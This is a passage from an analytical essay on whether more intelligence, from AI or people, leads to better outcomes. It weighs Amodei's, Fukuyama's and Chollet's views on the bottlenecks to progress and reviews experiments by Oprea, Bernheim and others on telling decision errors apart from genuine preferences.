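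Amodei's evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

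This pattern has explanations other than talent. A biologist who makes one discovery attracts money, equipment and good students, which help her make the next. Some of those 25 years also went on experiments to find out how the bacterial system works, which nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone.

Amodei recognises that intelligence is only one input. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), by the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpts a passage in which Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force. With ten planes and eight pilots, two more pilots put two more planes in the air, but a third adds nothing. He proposes asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. Economists would call the answer the marginal return to intelligence, which is the improvement in outcome from a little more cognitive capability when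 other inputs stay fixed.

He names five limits on that return. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Some problems need data that nobody has. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People may resist a change, or the law may require their involvement. Finally, no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics. The online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* lets users explore these limits field by field.

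He replies that these limits matter less over time. He expects other inputs to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but AI to find more and more ways around such limits later, although some will never disappear. For example, an air force that is short of pilots can build aircraft that fly without them.

Clinical trials are a good test of this reply. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation needs about 1,570 patients in each group, compared with about 63 if the benefit is half a standard deviation. A more intelligent drug designer could therefore make trials smaller by designing drugs that work better.

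Smaller trials still take time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing, manufacturing and review took up nearly all the time between, so a faster designer could have saved two days at most. Amodei believes that regulators should have approved such vaccines in about two months, but they would have had to change their procedures to do so.

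Amodei is less confident outside medicine. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, quotes his view that there is "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy and peace. AI can help both sides of a human conflict, and autocrats have much to gain from better propaganda and surveillance. Amodei also expects that poorer countries won't fully catch up in the first few years. In a later essay, he complains that AI could go from an amusing toy to full power in the several years Congress can take to act.

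Cowen agrees with much of *Machines of Loving Grace* but expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections, institutions and laws constrain it more than Amodei believes. Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objects that Amodei treats AI as staying only a little above the best humans for years. The commenter doubts anyone can be confident that more intellectual work than civilisation has ever put into any topic would find no way to speed up or get round the bottlenecks. Another suggests that humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times faster.

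Amodei gives a partial answer in a footnote. He expects AI to build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because inputs other than intelligence will come to limit the results. He also assumes that AI will obey the law. He writes that many institutions are inefficient, but that an AI that respects people's rights cannot simply override those institutions. Some of the limits he describes therefore hold only because he wants AI to respect them.

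### A machine that fits the model

Yudkowsky's agent is a rational actor, an idea AI researchers have long built on. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic homo economicus, which it calls *machina economicus*. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes called rationality "a shared construct between AI and economics".

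Some researchers propose that economic theory may fit machines better than it fits people. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A buyer who values a painting at $150 should bid exactly $150. Bidding more changes the result only when a rival has also bid more than $150, in which case she overpays, and bidding less changes it only when she loses a painting she could have had for under $150. People in experiments often bid too much anyway, whereas a programmer can write the correct strategy in one line of code.

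This gives economists a way to keep the rational-actor model. If software does more of the buying, selling and scheduling, the theory could come to describe markets well even though it describes people badly, and designers could write rules for agents that follow incentives exactly. The proposal concerns what machines might become, and it predates today's language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up human habits from it.

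Even a perfect *machina economicus* would support only part of the argument that more intelligence brings better outcomes. It would choose the best available action for whatever goal its owner gave it, but it might have few good options. If a landlord and a tenant each had such a machine, the machines would still bargain over the same rent.

### A water system everyone knows how to build

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2025), in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, denies that a lack of intelligence is holding back economic growth. He observes that people today have more combined cognitive ability than at any time in history, and that growth depends on making objects in the real world. Designers have to build things, watch them fail and try again. He thinks Silicon Valley has drawn the wrong lesson from software, which companies can copy to a billion users without building a new device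 each time.

Fukuyama's best example comes from a presentation by an engineer at a leading AI firm, who suggested that artificial general intelligence could soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that we already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and shopkeepers don't want the streets dug up. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many cities, armed "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who interferes.

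Most of these people understand their situation well. A water seller who threatens the engineers judges his own interests correctly, and if he became more intelligent, he might get better at stopping the pipes.

Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them". That is too strong, and he partly concedes this when he adds that what a city lacks is an implementation plan, since making plans is a cognitive task. Suppose a new water system would save residents $50 million a year. It costs $25 million a year to build and run, the water sellers lose $15 million in profits, and redundant workers lose $4 million in wages. The savings exceed these costs and losses by $6 million a year, so some bargain would leave everyone better off, and a good planner might find it.

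But the workers would have to trust the next mayor to keep paying them, and the city would be rewarding armed men for making threats. A planner who finds this bargain may still be unable to enforce it.

In 1993 the water authority in Phnom Penh lost about 72 percent of its water to leaks and theft. By 2008 the figure had fallen to about 6 percent under Ek Sonn Chan, a director who made powerful customers pay their bills. Ek's skill mattered a great deal, but he also had the authority to act and foreign donors to pay for new pipes. An adviser with the same ideas but without that authority or money would have achieved much less.

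Fukuyama also overstates the need for trial and error when he claims that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how objects behave in the material world. Engineers already simulate much of this behaviour, and a better designer might need 5 prototypes where others need 20. If each prototype takes a month to build and test, she saves 15 months but still has to wait five.

### Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

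Fukuyama accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines will become much more intelligent than people. François Chollet questions how far intelligence can improve. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", which leaves little room for improvement once the ball is nearly round, whereas people imagine making a tower taller.

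A guessing game shows how such a bound can arise. One player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. Asking "Is it 1?", then "Is it 2?", and so on takes about 500 questions on average, while halving the range each time takes about 10. Halving therefore saves about 490 questions, but more intelligence can't improve on it, because no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining numbers.

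Chollet grants that even smart individuals fall slightly short of the bound. He also grants that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can get most of these from notebooks, computers and other tools. His bound is separate from the irreducible error that limits forecasts.

An earlier paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), was more cautious about where the limit lies. It found no reason to think that human intelligence is close to any limit, and little reason to think that the limit is far above us. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replied that diminishing returns can still add up without end, as they do in the series

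1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This is true, but the total can grow very slowly. The series passes 10 after 12,367 terms and takes about 272 million to pass 20.

Some evidence suggests that the human brain is not near a limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an estimate that AI training could become ten thousand to a trillion times more efficient than human learning, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution searches blindly for better designs. The range is very wide, and it concerns how efficiently a machine could learn, so the estimate could be right even if the best possible reasoner were only slightly better than a very clever person.

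Results in mathematics are more direct evidence. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which human mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. People were clearly not near the limit of what could be done in that field, even with their tools. Chollet could attribute much of the success to speed and memory, but the argument for more capability doesn't depend on what caused the success.

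Noahpinion suggests that the room for improvement varies from task to task. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart, ordinary person if he recommended a place for lunch. AI may eventually far surpass Tao at mathematics but never recommend lunch places much better than a thoughtful friend does.

Even if there is a limit to how well each reasoner can think, the number of reasoners can still grow. Companies can build more data centres to run more copies of an AI, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Noahpinion adds that AI could help firms catch up with their rivals by handling data that no person could. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does this, because the knowledge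 consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. Sensors and cameras could record such work in other factories, and AI could suggest thousands of small changes to test. None of this requires a machine much smarter than a person, but someone still has to install the sensors and run the tests.

### What human error leaves for intelligence to do

If people were already homo economicus, greater intelligence could improve their decisions only by giving them new information or new options. That would still help a great deal. A perfectly rational patient with blood poisoning in 1900 would probably have died, because nobody had discovered penicillin. Most of Amodei's medical predictions are about discoveries of this sort, so they don't depend on patients or doctors choosing badly.

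Better advice can help people more when they make larger mistakes. The shopper who divided her budget at random could have gained the equivalent of a fifth of her income by choosing well. Economists who think people are nearly rational should therefore expect little from an AI that helps people choose among existing products. But people who neglect base rates and put off decisions may also ignore good advice.

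Not every apparent error is a real one, either. Suppose 100 homeowners could each cut their mortgage payments by $1,500 a year by switching to a new loan, but none has. Better thinking might appear to be worth $150,000 a year to them, but only 40 have misjudged the savings or not noticed that rates have fallen. Another 25 will move soon, so the fees would exceed their savings. The bank would turn down 20 who have lost their jobs, and the remaining 15 know about the offer but hate the paperwork.

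An adviser who explains the offer helps the first 40 and saves them $60,000. If software also fills in the forms, some of the last 15 may switch too. The software does nothing for those who are about to move or have no job.

The lenders lose most of what the homeowners gain. If the lenders also have capable AI, they may use it to write offers that are harder to compare. Better thinking on both sides could then leave the homeowners about where they started. A new medicine is different because it can help patients without making anyone else sicker.

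### What would test the four premises

Simple comparisons are not enough to establish whether more intelligence brings better outcomes. People who score well on reasoning tests often have richer parents and better schools, so higher incomes among them would not prove that better decisions were the cause. Likewise, a company that adopts AI may also have better managers, who could explain any better results. A useful test changes one factor at a time, or at least accounts for the others.

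| Premise | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes depend on decisions | People who choose better fare better than others with similar backgrounds and resources | Luck and starting position explain most of the difference |
| Decisions fall short because thinking has limits | People change their choices once they understand the options and need not calculate | They understand the options and choose the same way |
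| More capability removes the shortfall | Abler people and more capable AI models make fewer improvable choices on the same problems | Their choices differ mainly in taste, or the same errors persist |
| Other inputs do not bind, or intelligence finds ways round them | Output keeps rising as thinking gets cheaper, even where materials, experiments and approvals stay scarce | Output levels off, or good plans go unused |

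## Are the departures mistakes or preferences?

The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments valued a 5 percent chance of $100 at about $14, although it pays only $5 on average. Some may have enjoyed the thought of winning, and others may have guessed because working out a value was too much trouble. As with the three people who refused the same bet, we cannot tell from their answers alone whose choice a more capable adviser could improve.

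Whether decisions fall short because of people's limited reasoning ability depends on how many people are like the guessers. Since 2024, economists have run several experiments to separate mistakes from preferences, but they disagree about the results.

### Lotteries without the risk

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared gambles with payments that look like gambles but involve no risk. Subjects saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 10 that each held $25 and 90 that held nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid what was inside, so the subject had a 10 percent chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea called a mirror, the experimenter opened every box and paid the total divided by 100, which for this set was always $2.50.

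Oprea measured how much a subject valued a set by giving her a list of choices between the set and a sure amount that rose by $1 from row to row. If she preferred the set to $5 but preferred $6 to the set, she valued it at about $5.50. That valuation could reflect a taste for long shots if the set was a lottery, but it is an error if the set was a mirror, because she turned down $5 to receive $2.50.

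The 184 online subjects in the main experiment valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, and half of the subjects did the lotteries first. Most of the sets offered some chance of winning or losing $25, and two tested loss aversion. In one of these two, a subject chose between nothing and a set in which half the boxes took away $10 and the other half paid a larger prize. If the prize was $14, the mirror paid $2 for certain, so anyone who held out for a bigger prize turned down a sure $2.

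Subjects valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. They valued the mirrors in almost the same way. This fourfold pattern was about 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 percent of subjects showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

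A taste for risk can't explain how people value a payment that carries no risk. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a collection of possible payments is worth, and that policymakers should not treat this behaviour as a guide to what people want. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since describing the sets with four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea suspects that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and settle for a rough impression.

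He leaves open the possibility that people have real attitudes to risk. The extra loss aversion in lotteries might be a genuine dislike of losing, on top of the mistakes. When he gave university students more training and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern weakened in both versions, and loss aversion was only 54 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

### How random answers imitate prospect theory

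Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn explained their results on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Subjects had answered four multiple-choice questions about how the lotteries paid just before valuing them, and four about the mirrors just before valuing those. Three-quarters of the subjects got at least one question wrong. Among those who got all eight right, the median subject valued the mirrors at what they paid, but valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

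Many subjects also gave answers that make no sense under any theory, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 percent chance of the same amount. In Oprea's studies, 21 percent did this, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. Even among subjects who made no comprehension errors, 12.4 percent did.

Some of these people probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Simonsohn also points out that subjects who answer at random will appear to follow prospect theory. Suppose seven people in ten value every mirror correctly and the other three pick a row at random, so their answers average $12.50 for gains and −$12.50 for losses.

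| Mirror | True value | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a $25 gain | $2.50 | $5.50 | $2.50 |
| 90% of a $25 gain | $22.50 | $19.50 | $22.50 |
| 10% of a $25 loss | −$2.50 | −$5.50 | −$2.50 |
| 90% of a $25 loss | −$22.50 | −$19.50 | −$22.50 |

The averages show all four parts of the pattern, though nobody in the example is seeking or avoiding risk. Nearly every random answer is too high when the true value is near the bottom of the scale, as with 10 percent of $25, and too low when it is near the top, as with 90 percent. If the same three people also value the lotteries at random, their errors in the two versions will be correlated.

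Asking people to choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10 percent chance of $25 avoids this problem, because random answers push the result towards an even split. When Wu offered choices of this kind, subjects were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, although only about half took the 10 percent chance. The difference between unlikely and likely gains disappeared with mirrors.

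Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that his critics get their result by switching from averages to medians. Even among subjects who made no comprehension errors, the average mirror valuation departs from the true value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations is just as strong. He adds that he included the comprehension questions to teach the rules. Subjects had to correct each mistake before moving on, and the error rate had fallen by more than half by the last question about mirrors.

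Both sides are right about their statistics. As the table shows, a minority who err in one direction can move the average without moving the median. The median better reflects a typical careful subject, who in this group priced the mirrors correctly but the lotteries differently. So an inability to value a set of boxes does not explain why she paid extra for the long shot. But her lottery valuation may not be a considered preference, because valuing a lottery requires her to decide how much she minds the risk as well as do the sum that a mirror requires, and that decision may be harder.

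Simonsohn describes the random answers as measurement error. Oprea responds in *Reply to Data Colada* that he designed the mirrors to detect this behaviour. He has a point, because someone who answers at random could clearly choose better, whatever we call the error. But the subjects took part online and had a one-in-five chance of being paid for one of their answers. People probably take more care over a mortgage, and the weaker patterns among Oprea's better-paid students are consistent with this.

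### Two meanings of "preference"

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show these patterns but thinks this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that the departures they described must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", so they did not regard the departures as rational. They also did not confine them to risky choices, and they based their theory on general features of perception, such as the way people judge a temperature against the one they are used to.

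Wakker blames much of the confusion on the word "preference". Economists usually mean whatever a person's choices reveal, mistakes included, while Oprea means what the person really wants. Prospect theory describes preferences in the usual sense, and Oprea's data support it. Oprea says the patterns are real and may extend well beyond risk. His narrower sense is the useful one for judging what more capability could do, because a theory can predict a choice perfectly even when the chooser would be glad to have that choice corrected.

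In 2001 Wakker, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto proposed making such corrections by using prospect theory to remove the distortions from people's choices and recover their underlying tastes. Chloe, for example, turned down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. An adviser using this method would correct for her loss aversion and distorted probabilities, and tell her to accept. That would be good advice if her loss aversion is a mistake, but not if it is part of what she wants.

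### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues investigated whether any test can tell mistakes from preferences. They tried three methods of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. A typical task offered either $25 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The sure amount was $1 more than the lottery's average in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half. Someone who cared only about averages would take the sure amount half the time, and so would someone who chose at random. Subjects took it about three-quarters of the time, so carelessness alone cannot explain their caution.

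They also showed the common ratio effect, a relative of the Allais paradox. Suppose the experimenter cuts both chances to a fifth, so that the choice is between a 20 percent chance of $25 and a 16 percent chance of $30. Expected utility theory requires the same choice as before. With the utility of winning nothing set at zero, if

U(25) > 0.8 × U(30)

then 0.2 × U(25) > 0.16 × U(30). But subjects chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often after the cut.

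To test whether subjects understood the options, Bernheim and colleagues asked them to fill in a table with the chances and payments for each one before choosing. Subjects made errors in 11 percent of the tables. They took the sure amount 75 percent of the time when they had filled in the table correctly and 67 percent when they had not, so misunderstanding the options does not explain their caution.

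Another method is to ask people how confident they are in each choice. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber use a similar measure, which they call cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether her choice is the best one for her. Subjects took the safer option 43 percent of the time when they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, and 78 percent of the time when they were more confident. By this test, the gambles look like errors.

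In the third method, pattern matching, which Oprea used, an economist looks for the same pattern in tasks where it can only be an error. Bernheim and colleagues wrote some guaranteed payments as formulas, such as 0.8 × $30, and asked subjects to choose between that and a plain $25. Subjects picked the plain amount 64 percent of the time, though it was the right choice only half the time. They also showed a common ratio effect of 14 points, close to the 17 points with real gambles, so by this test the caution is an error.

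### What people mean by low confidence

To find out why the confidence test pointed the other way, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new subjects to explain their doubts and offered them eight possible reasons. In half of the risky choices, subjects gave top importance to the risk in the option they had chosen. Someone who buys a lottery ticket, for example, may doubt that she will win without doubting that she wants the ticket. Subjects gave top importance to a reason that implied they might have chosen badly, such as having misunderstood the options or used a shortcut, in only 22 percent of the risky choices. That share rose to 38 percent when the experimenters used Enke and colleagues' more precise question about confidence.

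In riskless tasks, subjects rated such reasons most important 52 percent of the time, so low confidence is a better sign of error there.

Doubt may still distort people's answers. Enke and Graeber showed that prospect theory's patterns can arise when people who are unsure of a value pull their answer towards some default. For example, someone who gives three-quarters weight to the true value of $2.50 and one-quarter to a midpoint of $12.50 will say $5. If most people did this, the median answer would also move away from the true value. Among Oprea's subjects who made no comprehension errors, the median valuation of mirrors barely moved, so most of them can't have been doing this with mirrors.

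### Removing the confusion

Bernheim and colleagues suspected that their riskless tasks had confused people. To reduce the confusion, they had some subjects describe each option before choosing, and showed others a notice in a red box that the task involved no risk. They also ran an experiment with 1,200 subjects in a format close to Oprea's, in which subjects received either the value of one ticket drawn from a bag or the average value of all the tickets.

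The results below are in percent for the sure option and in percentage points for the common ratio effect. Someone who always chose the higher payment in the riskless tasks would score 50 on the first and 0 on the second.

| Condition | Sure option, gambles | Sure option, riskless | Common ratio effect, gambles | Common ratio effect, riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described options after all choices | 76 | 64 | 17 | 14 |
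| Described options before each choice | 74 | 55 | 15 | 6 |
| Red-box reminder | 77 | 56 | 14 | 8 |
| Format like Oprea's, with reminder | 76 | 53 | 10 | 2 |
| Format like Oprea's, subjects with no comprehension errors | 81 | 49 | 16 | 0 |

People stayed cautious throughout with real gambles. In the riskless tasks, most of the resemblance to those choices disappeared once people understood that there was no risk. The descriptions that subjects wrote before choosing also suggest that misunderstanding was the cause. In 12 percent of riskless tasks they described a guaranteed payment as a gamble, and in those tasks they took the plain amount 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent in the other riskless tasks.

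Oprea has suggested that people who fail comprehension questions are just inattentive and take the same shortcuts in every task. If so, people who pass should be less cautious with real gambles as well. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiments, those who passed were slightly more cautious, although in Oprea's own data they tended to be less cautious.

Even people who knew there was no risk were slightly more likely to choose options that needed no calculation. In one experiment, when the second option paid more, subjects chose it 93 percent of the time if only the first option required arithmetic, but 84 percent if only the second did. They seem to have distrusted their own arithmetic, a problem a calculator would fix.

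Pattern matching therefore gives little reason to think that caution about small bets is a mistake. It could still be a mistake that riskless tasks don't reproduce, such as an unthinking habit of taking the sure thing. The test of understanding might not detect such a habit, since even in the riskless tasks it missed about a quarter of the objectively wrong choices.

### Complexity and noise

Some options are also harder to compare than others. Enke and Cassidy Shubatt built indices of how complex a choice between lotteries is and tested them on a million decisions in 11,000 problems. The most important component measures how much a person has to weigh up to find the better option. It takes the average gap between the two options' payoffs and subtracts the difference between their average payoffs. When the choice is between $10 for sure and $11 for sure, both figures are $1, so the measure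 is zero. When the alternative to the $10 is an even chance of $22 or nothing, it is still worth $1 more on average, but it pays $10 less half the time and $12 more the other half. The average gap is then $11, and the measure is 10.

Complexity made people's choices much noisier, and it explained more of their estimated errors than the closeness of the options' values did. Random errors can also look like caution. Suppose a lottery is worth $2 more on average than a sure amount. If 30 percent of people who don't mind risk answer at random because the comparison is hard, about 15 percent will take the sure amount, and an economist who ignores errors will conclude that they dislike risk. Random errors could not have produced the caution in Bernheim and colleagues' tasks, where the sure amount was the better deal half the time, but they may have inflated estimates of risk aversion from other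 experiments.

People may also dislike complexity itself. In three large experiments, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues found that most people undervalue options they find complex, by more than risk aversion, false beliefs or inattention can explain. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, show how such a dislike could form part of a person's preferences. In one version of their model, the value of a lottery is its expected utility minus a cost, κ, that depends on n, the number of different prizes:

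V = Σ P(x) × u(x) − κ(n)

Suppose a woman values money at face value but subtracts $1 from a lottery's value for every prize after the first. An even chance of $20 or nothing is worth $9 to her. If half of the $20 tickets now pay $20.10, the lottery has three prizes instead of two and is worth about $8.03 to her, so she likes it less although no ticket has become worse. The same formula describes her whether she dislikes long lists of prizes in themselves or marks the lottery down because comparing prizes takes effort. A machine that did the comparing would improve her choice only in the second case, because in the first there is nothing to correct.

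Another way to look for mistakes is to compare people's choices with the rules they endorse. Dong and Mononen cite a study by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, who asked subjects which rules they wanted their choices to follow. About 82 percent endorsed the rule that changing a part two lotteries share should not change which one they prefer. Most people who face the Allais problem break a closely related rule. Someone who breaks a rule she has endorsed has some reason to reconsider, as Savage did, although she can't tell from the rule which of her two choices to change.

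Confusion can also be mistaken for kindness. *Clearing up confusion without biasing the subject*, a 2026 project, cites a study of five standard economic games in which between 20 and 70 percent of subjects misunderstood the rules, and those who misunderstood behaved more generously. Other researchers have found that a real tendency to cooperate remains after thorough training. The project is developing a chatbot to explain the rules of Oprea's experiment without giving subjects advice or doing the valuation for them. This would help separate confusion from the other causes, but so far its developers have tested the chatbot only on simulated subjects.

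### How much could be improved?

The share of risk-taking that could be improved is not yet known, but Bernheim and colleagues' gambles allow a rough estimate. In about 11 percent of choices, subjects misunderstood the options. If those subjects had chosen like the others, the sure amount would have been chosen 75 percent of the time instead of 74, so explaining the options would have made people slightly more cautious.

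Noise accounts for some of the other departures. When subjects faced two versions of the same gamble, 6 percent chose inconsistently, preferring the lottery to the higher sure amount but the lower sure amount to the lottery. Someone tossing a coin would do this a quarter of the time, so we would see 6 percent if a little under a quarter of the pairs were coin tosses and the rest were consistent. Some of these people may have been nearly indifferent, in which case a better choice would gain them almost nothing. Counting both misunderstandings and noise, between a tenth and a third of the choices look unreliable. Fewer were wrong, since a confused or careless person often picks the right option by luck.

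That leaves most of the caution unexplained. An adviser could check that Chloe understands her bet and show her what a lifetime of refusing such bets would cost. If she still refused the bet, none of these tests could show that she was wrong.

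## Do people with higher cognitive ability choose and fare better?

If caution about small bets is a mistake that better thinking would correct, people who think better should show less of it. The same applies to neglecting base rates, putting off the gym and other departures from the rational-actor model. Psychologists and economists have therefore compared people's choices with their cognitive ability, measured by tests of reasoning, numeracy or intelligence. A difference between people of higher and lower ability doesn't show which group is right, since they may want different things. But if the most able people make a mistake as often as everyone else, a little more ability is unlikely to prevent it.

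### Where ability helps

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many classic biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. Students with higher ability were as likely as others to neglect base rates, to let an arbitrary number sway an estimate, and to answer differently when the same facts were worded differently. They were also as likely to stick with something because of money already spent, and to overvalue certainty as people do in the Allais problem.

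In a further experiment, people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to four biases. One is denominator neglect, such as preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 over 1 in 10 because eight is more than one. Another is probability matching. Suppose a light flashes red 70 percent of the time and green 30 percent, in random order, and a player earns a dollar for each correct guess. Many people guess red about 70 percent of the time, which makes them right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of flashes. Guessing red every time would make them right on 70 percent.

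People with higher cognitive ability also showed less belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A typical test asks whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from the premises that everything people smoke is good for the health and that people smoke cigarettes. It does follow, and subjects are warned to treat the premises as true. Stanovich and his colleagues think higher ability makes it easier to set a belief aside, but only when something like this warning prompts people to do so.

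Framing experiments usually show each participant only one description of a choice. For example, one group reads that 90 percent of patients survive an operation, and another reads that 10 percent die. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article published by the British Psychological Society, reports that base-rate neglect, framing effects and several other biases are largely independent of intelligence when each subject sees only one version. Most real decisions are also presented in only one version. A patient whose surgeon mentions only the survival rate might benefit more from an assistant that restates it as a death rate than from a few extra IQ points.

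### Were the students too similar?

A commenter in the forum thread *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* objects that most of these data come from students in the upper half of SAT takers (the SAT is an American university entrance test), and suspects that the correlations would be much higher in the general population.

Cutting off the lower half of a bell curve leaves about 60 percent of its spread, so a correlation of 0.30 in the whole population would shrink to about 0.19 among the students. The objection could therefore explain why researchers missed a modest link, but not why they would miss a strong one.

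Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people with a wide range of ability. Their rationality tests covered base rates, the conjunction fallacy (rating a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it) and a four-card logic puzzle. After statistically removing the random error in individual tests, they found a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and general intelligence, which would mean that intelligence accounts for about 29 percent of the differences in rationality. Attention control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and suppress an automatic response, explained part of the link.

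Individual biases are much more weakly linked to cognitive ability, even in large samples. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* tested 1,460 people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10. People who did well on such puzzles were only slightly less prone to framing effects (correlation −0.12) and conjunction errors (−0.10), and their skill with numbers accounted for both links.

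Measurement error explains some of the gap between these figures and 0.54. *Overemphasized “g”* argues that researchers who want to separate rationality from intelligence must first show that their measures of bias are reliable. If three-quarters of the variation in a bias score is chance, a true correlation of 0.54 will appear as 0.27, even if the intelligence test has no error. So the student studies probably understated how much ability helps with problems that have a right answer, though it probably helps much less when nothing alerts people to the trap.

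### Reasoning for one's own side

Myside bias means judging evidence and arguments in a way that favours what one already believes. In the 1980s the psychologist David Perkins asked people to list arguments on a public issue. More intelligent people thought of more arguments, but the extra ones mostly supported their own side.

Stanovich and West told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, the car they actually described, and 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among people above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

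Some of that gap may reflect a preference for protecting compatriots, since the German car would endanger Americans and the Ford would endanger Germans.

The two psychologists also asked students about issues in which they had a personal stake. For example, smokers were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. The psychologists found this myside bias on 15 questions, and students with higher cognitive ability showed no less of it on any of them. Beliefs about second-hand smoke are harder to excuse as preferences, since the evidence is the same for everyone.

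Later studies disagree about whether higher ability makes the bias worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret gun control data in line with their politics. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative American sample. Their result fits the earlier finding that ability neither cures the bias nor makes it worse.

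People can also have good reasons for favouring their own side. Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025), in *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, found that people who scored high on open-mindedness and intellectual humility showed stronger myside bias and were also more accurate in judging arguments for their own side. Someone who has thought for years about whether to allow the sale of kidneys may be right to give less weight to a familiar argument against her view.

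A direct correction may do more than a general capacity to reason. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with more than 1,000 people in total, in which readers saw a false news report and then a correction. As with belief bias, ability mattered once somebody had pointed out the error. How far readers changed their attitudes after the correction was associated with their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but not with how much they enjoyed thinking.

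### Caution and impatience over small sums

Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is "Behavioral"?*, studied students at one high school in Santiago, Chile. Most had attended the school since they were four or five, so differences in schooling could not explain much. Five questions offered a choice between a certain 250 pesos (about 40 cents at the time) and an even chance of winning a sum that varied by question from 400 to 1,000 pesos. Six more offered a choice between 500 pesos now and a sum a week later that varied from 450 to 950 pesos.

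Students with higher maths scores more often chose the gambles that paid better on average, and more often waited for a larger sum. In the first study, of 92 students, those who scored one standard deviation higher in maths were about 50 percent more likely to choose the higher-average option in every gamble, and about a third more likely to wait for the larger sum every time. A second study, of 81 students, found the same link with patience but a weaker one with choices about risk.

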